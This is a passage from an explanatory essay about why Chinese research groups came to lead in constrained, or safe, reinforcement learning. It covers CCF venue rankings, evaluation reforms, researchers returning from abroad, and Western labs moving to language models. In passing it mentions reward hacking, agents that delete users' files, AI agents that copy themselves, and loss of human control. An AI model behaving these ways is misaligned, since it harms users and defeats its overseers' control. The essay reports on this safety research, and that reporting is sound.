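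CCF has no authority over universities, but many departments use its classes to judge students and staff. Peking University's discipline of intelligence science recommends every venue in classes A and B of the latest CCF edition, plus journals of its own choice, including one about intelligent vehicles. In August 2019, Tsinghua's computer science degree committee wrote its own list to accompany the basic requirements for students' research results. The list gives first priority to class A submissions. Hiring and promotion committees often look at the same classes, but departments weigh them differently and few publish their rules in detail.

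The ranking changes every few years. CCF published its 2022 edition on 8 March 2023, after a review that began in January 2021. According to another Chinese summary, CCF added 19 journals and 19 conferences and moved 3 journals and 6 conferences up. In June 2024, a CCF notice changed the details of four conferences, including a class C meeting on wireless algorithms that had added artificial intelligence to its name. A newer edition seems to have followed. A copy of the AI rankings that circulated in 2026 lists seven conferences in class A. They include ICLR, a major machine learning conference that was missing from the 2019 and 2022 editions, but no longer include IJCAI.

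Those two changes would address a complaint from 2019, when that year's edition appeared and a Chinese news report quoted users of the website Zhihu who wanted ICLR in class A and both IJCAI and AAAI moved down to class B. P3O appeared at IJCAI in 2022, when the list still put IJCAI in class A with NeurIPS and ICML. If the 2026 copy is right, the same paper would earn a student less credit today.

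The venues of the ten constrained methods on OmniSafe's list give little evidence that CCF's ranking steered the work. Both mainland Chinese methods, P3O and CUP, appeared at class A conferences, as the explanation predicts, but so did five of the other eight, from Berkeley, New York University and Huawei's British laboratory. Class A consists mostly of conferences where the whole field already wants to publish, and those groups had their own reasons for wanting to publish at ICML and NeurIPS.

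CCF's conference rankings don't explain why two ambitious Peking University papers went to ICLR. *SafeDreamer* and *Safe RLHF* both appeared there in 2024, when CCF did not rank the conference. The researchers were evidently willing to forgo a ranked conference for one respected abroad.

The CCF list may have done more for software. *OmniSafe* appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, a class A journal with a section for open-source programs. A department that counts publications by class could therefore give the same credit for writing and maintaining a library as for proving a theorem. Universities often ignore such software work, though the journal is open to researchers everywhere. CCF's conference rules are less generous. The 2019 edition counted only full-length papers, not short papers, demonstrations or workshops.

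### The reforms since 2020

Chinese ministries tried during these same years to weaken the link between papers and careers. In February 2020 the Ministry of Education and the Ministry of Science and Technology told universities to stop using counts of papers in the Science Citation Index, a database of journals, as a direct basis for judging researchers. They also told them to stop paying cash for such papers, and discouraged them from requiring publication in an indexed journal for a degree.

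The science ministry asked assessors to read a few representative works by each researcher instead of relying on totals. It said that papers in influential Chinese journals, in leading international journals and at top academic conferences deserved special weight. In October 2020, China's top leadership issued a wider plan to reform how the country evaluates students, teachers and universities.

The reforms discouraged counting papers much more than they discouraged ranking venues. If a researcher can put forward only a few works, each one has to come from a good venue, and a list of good venues becomes more useful to a busy committee. Computer scientists already published their best work at conferences, so the explicit mention of top conferences probably helped them. Under these rules, one class A paper on constrained RL should count for more than several minor journal articles.

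Some Chinese universities still use conference lists. Zhejiang University's 2026 list of recognised conferences for undergraduates includes a congress on Marx and meetings on computer security and chip design. A Shanghai Jiao Tong University page of 2026 deadlines sorts conferences by CCF rank.

It is hard to say how the reforms affected the number of constrained RL papers. They came a year or two before the burst of 2021 and 2022, so they could have contributed to it. But they applied to every science, and there is no obvious reason they would favour constrained RL over, say, image recognition. A useful study would compare departments that changed their graduation rules in different years and check whether their students then moved towards topics with quick, standard experiments.

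### Why China, why constraints, why then?

The shared benchmark best explains the timing. Safety Gym came out in November 2019. A student who downloaded it the following spring and learned the field would have submitted a paper in 2021 or 2022, when the Chinese methods appeared. Safety Gym also helps explain the choice of topic, because it gave constrained RL a common way to compare methods, which most other branches of AI safety still lacked. Alignment researchers, for example, had no comparable test of whether a machine's goals matched its owner's.

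But the benchmark was American, free and in English, so it was as useful in Haifa, where RCPO came from, as in Beijing. Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe, the tools that now give China its clearest lead, can't explain why Chinese researchers entered the field, because they appeared in 2023, after CUP and P3O, though they may explain why later students stayed.

Low cost only partly explains why researchers chose this topic. A laboratory that can't afford to train a chatbot can study many other cheap subjects, including ordinary RL on the same simulated robots. Cost doesn't explain the timing either, because small networks and simulated robots were already cheap in 2017, when CPO came out. Chips became a special problem for China only after the burst had begun.

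Of the three incentives, only the CCF list is specific to China. It can explain why a student in Hangzhou might care more about a conference's exact rank than a student in Toronto, but not why that student would write about cost limits, since NeurIPS and ICML accept papers on every branch of machine learning. The list also first appeared about ten years before the burst, and its 2019 edition kept the previous edition's seven class A conferences for AI.

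If these incentives together drew researchers in, Chinese researchers should be strong in every branch of RL with cheap experiments and a good public benchmark. They may well be. The proposed count of constrained RL papers could test this if it also covered learning from logged data and multi-agent RL as controls.

If saving compute mattered more in China, papers led by Chinese groups should use fewer tasks, fewer seeds and robots that take less compute to simulate than papers on the same subject from elsewhere. The examples here don't show this pattern. OpenAI recommended the reduced set of tasks, Carnegie Mellon shortened the episodes, and Ji and colleagues in Beijing ran 54 environments, including Doggo.

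The incentives also explain little about who did the work. Several dozen Chinese universities had similar computers, the same free software and some version of the same list, but it was one team at Peking University that rebuilt OpenAI's tools.

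## Did returning researchers and a Western change of focus open the way?

Researchers who trained abroad may have brought constrained RL back to China, or Western laboratories may have dropped the subject and left room for others. Yaodong Yang, who led the Peking team that rebuilt OpenAI's tools, had studied and worked in London for years. By the time his team published its versions, the OpenAI researchers who wrote the originals had turned to language models.

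### Who brought what home

Yang earned his first degree at the University of Science and Technology of China, then a master's at Imperial College London and a doctorate at University College London. According to the Berggruen Institute's *Yaodong Yang*, a short profile, he worked for the insurer American International Group, Huawei's British research arm and King's College London before he joined Peking University. *Yaodong YANG* (2023), a biography on a Singapore government website, says he leads the university's PAIR Lab, which works on decision making and value alignment.

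Yang's doctorate was on multi-agent RL, and he came to constrained RL through colleagues in Europe. In October 2021 he, Shangding Gu of the Technical University of Munich and several others published a version of constrained policy optimization for teams of robots. One co-author was Jun Wang of University College London, who had supervised Yang's doctorate. Wang also co-wrote the 2022 safe RL review by Gu and colleagues, and the paper Sauté RL, from Huawei's British lab.

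Jianyu Chen is closer to the usual idea of a returning scholar. He studied at Tsinghua, took a doctorate at Berkeley in Masayoshi Tomizuka's control laboratory, where he worked on planning for self-driving cars, and returned to Tsinghua in 2020. He then co-wrote feasible actor-critic and the reachability method that followed it. Changliu Liu had also gone from Tsinghua to Tomizuka's laboratory a few years earlier, but she stayed in the United States and set up the Carnegie Mellon group that produced SCPO and GUARD.

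Chinese media call Chen and three other Tsinghua professors the "Berkeley Four". Yi Wu was the first of them to return, and his KrASIA interview, *What will define AI?*, is one of the few direct accounts of why they came back. In August 2018, after an internship at ByteDance in Beijing, Wu decided to return, and he joined Tsinghua that October. He saw great opportunity in China's development and felt that Chinese professionals in the United States faced a ceiling unless they became "fully American". He urged his Berkeley classmates to follow, and some did. None of his reasons concern safety, and his work is on RL in general.

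Yanan Sui is the clearest example of a researcher who brought the subject back to China. As a doctoral student at Caltech, he published a method in 2015 for learning by trial and error when a bad trial can hurt someone. It starts from a few settings already known to be safe, uses a statistical model to predict which neighbouring settings are also safe, and tries only those. One test was electrical stimulation of the spinal cord, where too strong a current hurts the patient. In 2020, by then at Tsinghua, Sui and Akifumi Wachi published a method for exploring safely in a CMDP, a year before the main burst of Chinese papers.

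| Researcher | Abroad | Main subject there | Safe RL work in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yaodong Yang | London | Several agents learning at once | CUP, Safety-Gymnasium, OmniSafe, Safe RLHF |
| Jianyu Chen | Berkeley | Planning for self-driving cars | Feasible actor-critic and the reachability method |
| Yanan Sui | Caltech | Safe trial and error | Safe exploration in CMDPs |
| Xianyuan Zhan | Purdue | Transport | CPQ and DeepThermal |

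Only one of the four had worked mainly on safety abroad. The others returned with training in RL, control or data analysis and took up constraints later. The return of these researchers therefore explains why China had people able to do this work, and why several of them had positions there by about 2020, but not why they chose constrained RL. A wave of returning RL specialists should have strengthened Chinese RL as a whole, and constrained RL no more than other areas.

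Many of the people who did the work had not gone abroad. Feasible actor-critic, CPQ, P3O and CUP all had first authors who were then at Chinese universities. Shengbo Eben Li, who leads the Tsinghua vehicle group, took his doctorate at Tsinghua before spending time at American universities.

A stronger version of the explanation is that a few returnees supplied the contacts and ambition, and home-trained students did the rest. That describes Yang's laboratory well, but it is only one laboratory, and nobody knows whether it would have formed around a professor who had never left China.

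### The students who stayed away

If returning scholars strengthened Chinese research, departing students must have weakened it. One example is Qisong Yang, who wrote the doctoral thesis *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) at Delft University of Technology. Yang was born in Hubei and took a master's degree at Xidian University in Xi'an, where CPQ's first author also had a post. Xidian partly supported the Delft research, but a count by affiliation credits it entirely to the Netherlands.

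The first method in the thesis appeared in February 2021, three months before feasible actor-critic. It adjusts a Lagrange multiplier to limit the CVaR, the average cost of the worst episodes, so it must estimate how cost varies between episodes as well as its mean. The simpler of two versions assumes that total cost follows a bell curve, so the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes is the mean $\mu$ plus about 2.67 standard deviations $\sigma$.

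The robot that hits a person in one episode out of 100, at a cost of 2,000, has a mean cost of 20 and a standard deviation of 199. A bell curve with those values gives an average of about $20+2.67\times199\approx550$ for the worst 1% of episodes, but the true average is 2,000. Qisong Yang acknowledges that the approximation can underestimate the danger. The second version instead learns the shape of the distribution from the data. It behaved more cautiously and adapted better in complex environments.

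The rest of the thesis deals with harm during training. An agent first trains without a task or reward in a laboratory, where accidents are tolerable, and learns to visit as many different situations as it can while keeping its safety cost low. When the real task begins and accidents are no longer acceptable, the policy it learned guides a second policy, and this guidance fades as the second policy becomes reliable. Few of the Chinese methods built on average cost addressed harm during training so directly.

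Carnegie Mellon also gained from people who had first studied in China, such as Changliu Liu. The movement of researchers therefore probably raised the output of several countries, and on balance it could have either raised or lowered China's share.

### The code OpenAI left behind

The first evidence for a Western retreat is that OpenAI did not maintain the algorithms it released with Safety Gym. They ran on the first version of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, and Google had released the second version seven weeks before Safety Gym came out.

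In January 2020 OpenAI announced that it was standardizing on the PyTorch library. It published a PyTorch edition of its introductory deep RL course, written by Joshua Achiam, but did not convert the safety code he had co-written. Within a few years, students had to install an outdated version of Python to run that code.

Ji and colleagues attribute the lack of a standard library partly to neglect, but they also stress that safe RL is hard to program because it combines ordinary RL with constrained optimization and control theory. Their library, OmniSafe, goes well beyond repairing the old code. It runs automatic checks on its code, explains how the algorithms follow from the theory, and lets beginners work through examples in a web browser. OpenAI had no commercial reason to do this kind of work.

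The software gap lasted about three and a half years, from late 2019 to the spring of 2023. The Chinese algorithms of 2021 and 2022 all appeared during it, when everyone faced the same ageing code, so OpenAI's neglect can't have given Chinese researchers an advantage. That neglect explains the demand for OmniSafe and Safety-Gymnasium much better than it explains the earlier algorithms.

Researchers outside China responded too. Carnegie Mellon's GUARD also came out in 2023. OpenAI had also stopped maintaining Gym, its much larger general library for RL. Volunteers mostly outside China took it over, and in 2022 a new nonprofit, the Farama Foundation, released its successor, Gymnasium. Abandoned American code created an opening for any group with the people and patience to build a replacement.

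### Where the Western safety researchers went

Three people wrote the Safety Gym paper: Alex Ray, Achiam and Dario Amodei. Their later publications show how they left the subject.

Amodei was already moving to language models before Safety Gym appeared. In September 2019, two months earlier, he co-wrote a paper with Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI on training language models with human preferences. A year later he co-wrote a paper that applied the same approach to summaries, and in 2021 he and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which has worked on language models from the start. Ray co-wrote the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, the method behind ChatGPT's training. Achiam stayed with constraints longest, co-writing the PID Lagrangian paper in 2020, but by March 2023 OpenAI's report on GPT-4 listed him among its many authors.

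DeepMind's change of focus is easiest to date from the subjects of its papers. Its safety layer and its Lyapunov method both came out in 2018. In March 2021 Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind published a paper on how language systems could go wrong, and in September 2022 DeepMind presented Sparrow, a chatbot trained partly to obey a list of rules. Sparrow had one model to predict which answers people preferred and another to predict whether an answer broke a rule. These resembled the separate reward and cost models of *Safe RLHF* a year later, except that DeepMind added the two scores together and set no limit on the second.

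DeepMind still used constraints. In 2022 its researchers trained an agent to compress YouTube videos, maximizing picture quality under a cap on file size. This is constrained RL, but its purpose isn't safety, since exceeding the cap wastes bandwidth without hurting anyone.

### What safe exploration was thought to leave out

The retreat explanation would be stronger if Western researchers had written that they tried constrained RL and found it inadequate, but their writing only partly supports this. In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei co-wrote, listed safe exploration as one of five problems, along with harmful side effects, reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the designer didn't intend), supervision that is too expensive to provide often, and changes in the environment after training. It said that engineers can often avoid trouble by hard-coding a response to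 known dangers. For example, a robot helicopter can switch to a fixed manoeuvre when it gets too near the ground. This works only when designers can list the dangers in advance, which the paper predicted would become harder as machines grew more autonomous.

In 2017, DeepMind researchers published a set of small test environments for safety that distinguished more sharply between two kinds of problem. In specification problems, the reward fails to express what the designer wants. In robustness problems, the reward is right but the agent may still do badly. They put safe exploration under robustness, so anyone who thought the main danger from advanced AI was a wrong goal would regard it as useful but secondary. That view was common among Western alignment researchers and seems fair, although a cost function learned from human judgements also bears on specification.

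Language models weakened the case further. A robot that explores badly may break a vase or injure someone, but a chatbot's terrible answers in training are seen only by paid labellers or another model, so preventing harm during learning mostly means protecting the labellers. Constraints can still help make the finished model behave well, which is how Peking's group used them. Software agents may bring the older problem back, since an agent that learns by operating real accounts can delete somebody's files.

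Language models were improving very fast, and people who worried about powerful AI wanted to study the most powerful systems available. This is a simpler explanation for why Amodei and his colleagues left than that they judged constrained RL a failure, and none of the evidence here shows that they left for that reason.

### Which came first?

| Date | Western laboratories | Chinese groups |
|---|---|---|
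| Sept 2019 | OpenAI trains language models on human preferences | |
| Nov 2019 | OpenAI releases Safety Gym | |
| July 2020 | PID Lagrangian (Berkeley and OpenAI) | Wachi and Sui's method, with Tsinghua |
| Feb–March 2021 | Delft's worst-case method; DeepMind's paper on language systems | First version of DeepThermal |
| May–July 2021 | | Feasible actor-critic; CPQ |
| 2022 | InstructGPT; CVPO (Carnegie Mellon); Sparrow; ChatGPT | CUP; P3O; the reachability method |
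| 2023 | GUARD and SCPO (Carnegie Mellon) | OmniSafe; Safety-Gymnasium; Safe RLHF |

The burst of Chinese work began after OpenAI's safety researchers had started to move on, but before language models took most of the field's attention at the end of 2022. This timing fits the explanation that OpenAI's retreat opened the way, but not the explanation that Chinese groups moved in after ChatGPT drew other researchers away, because the main Chinese algorithms already existed by November 2022.

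Even at OpenAI, the order of events proves little, because a retreat matters only if it leaves noticeably fewer researchers in the field. Safety Gym had three authors, and their departure hardly changed the number of people in the West who worked on constraints. ETH Zurich published its world-model method LAMBDA in 2022, Carnegie Mellon's output grew in 2022 and 2023, and the Delft thesis came out in June 2023. A student in Hangzhou who chose constrained RL in 2020 still had many active Western competitors.

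The retreat may also have worked indirectly, through students' choices. Ambitious students tend to copy the best-known laboratories. Once OpenAI and DeepMind were publishing mainly on language models, Western students interested in safety had a strong reason to follow, because that work could lead to internships and jobs. Chinese students had fewer of those jobs within reach and so less reason to switch. That would tilt the balance towards China without any fall in Western output. This explanation fits the dates, but the best Chinese group soon switched to language models too.

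### Peking made the same move

*AI Safety in China #1*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that follows AI safety, covered the three months to mid-August 2023. Its main findings included research on making reinforcement learning safer, and one of its two technical items was about Yang's lab. Since May, the lab had released both OmniSafe and Beaver, an open-source project that applied *Safe RLHF* to language models. Concordia AI welcomed the interest in alignment but was unsure how promising the approach was.

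So the Peking group released its main library for robots and its first tool for chatbots within a few months of each other, much as OpenAI had published on language models two months before it released Safety Gym. That October Jiaming Ji, the first author of OmniSafe, led a long survey of AI alignment. Yang is now also chief scientist for language-model safety at the Beijing Academy of AI, and has led alignment work on the Chinese models Baichuan2 and Pengcheng Naohai. Yang did more than anyone else to build China's reputation in constrained RL, but within about two years of the burst he had moved to language models, as OpenAI's researchers had, or at least divided his work between the two subjects.

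Concordia's later reports show how quickly language models took over Chinese AI safety research. Its October 2023 survey found at least thirteen notable Chinese laboratories publishing on AI safety. The summary, reproduced in a forum post as *new report on the state of ai safety in china* (2023), describes mostly variants of RLHF, along with robustness and interpretability, and does not mention safe RL for robots.

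| Period | Papers a month | Key research groups |
|---|---|---|
| April–October 2023 | 6 | 13, under a looser definition |
| November 2023–April 2024 | nearly 15 | 11 |
| 2024 as a whole | about 18 | 24 by December |
| June 2025 | about 36 | |
| April 2026 | 57 | 28 |

The first two rows come from Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), the third from Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), and the last two from EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), which reports on the July 2026 edition. From 2024, a group counted as key if one of its senior researchers had guided at least three papers.

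The table doesn't prove that Chinese AI safety research grew and moved away from constrained RL, because Concordia AI counted only papers on large models and on AI for science. It said openly that this excluded many safety papers on smaller models. Papers on small networks that steer simulated robots could never qualify. Yang's lab was among the eleven key groups of 2024, but OmniSafe can't have contributed to its selection. The figures show what people in the field had come to mean by AI safety, but not whether papers on robots under a cost limit became rarer.

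The themes that Concordia AI highlighted fit the same pattern. For 2024, it named the risks of AI in science, methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge, and the use of interpretability to monitor models. Seventeen papers that year had "agent" in the title. In late 2025, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* highlighted papers on safe protein models, AI agents that copy themselves, and defences against malicious retraining. By spring 2026, *AI Safety in China #26* was reporting work by Tsinghua, Shanghai Jiao Tong and other universities on the security of OpenClaw, a software agent. Of the twelve headlines from May to October 2026 in the archive of *AI Safety in China*, several concern open models or the loss of human control, and none concerns constrained RL.

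Work on robots has continued in projects such as Peking University's SafeVLA. But in 2026, most established AI safety groups in China study language models and agents, as most in California did a few years earlier.
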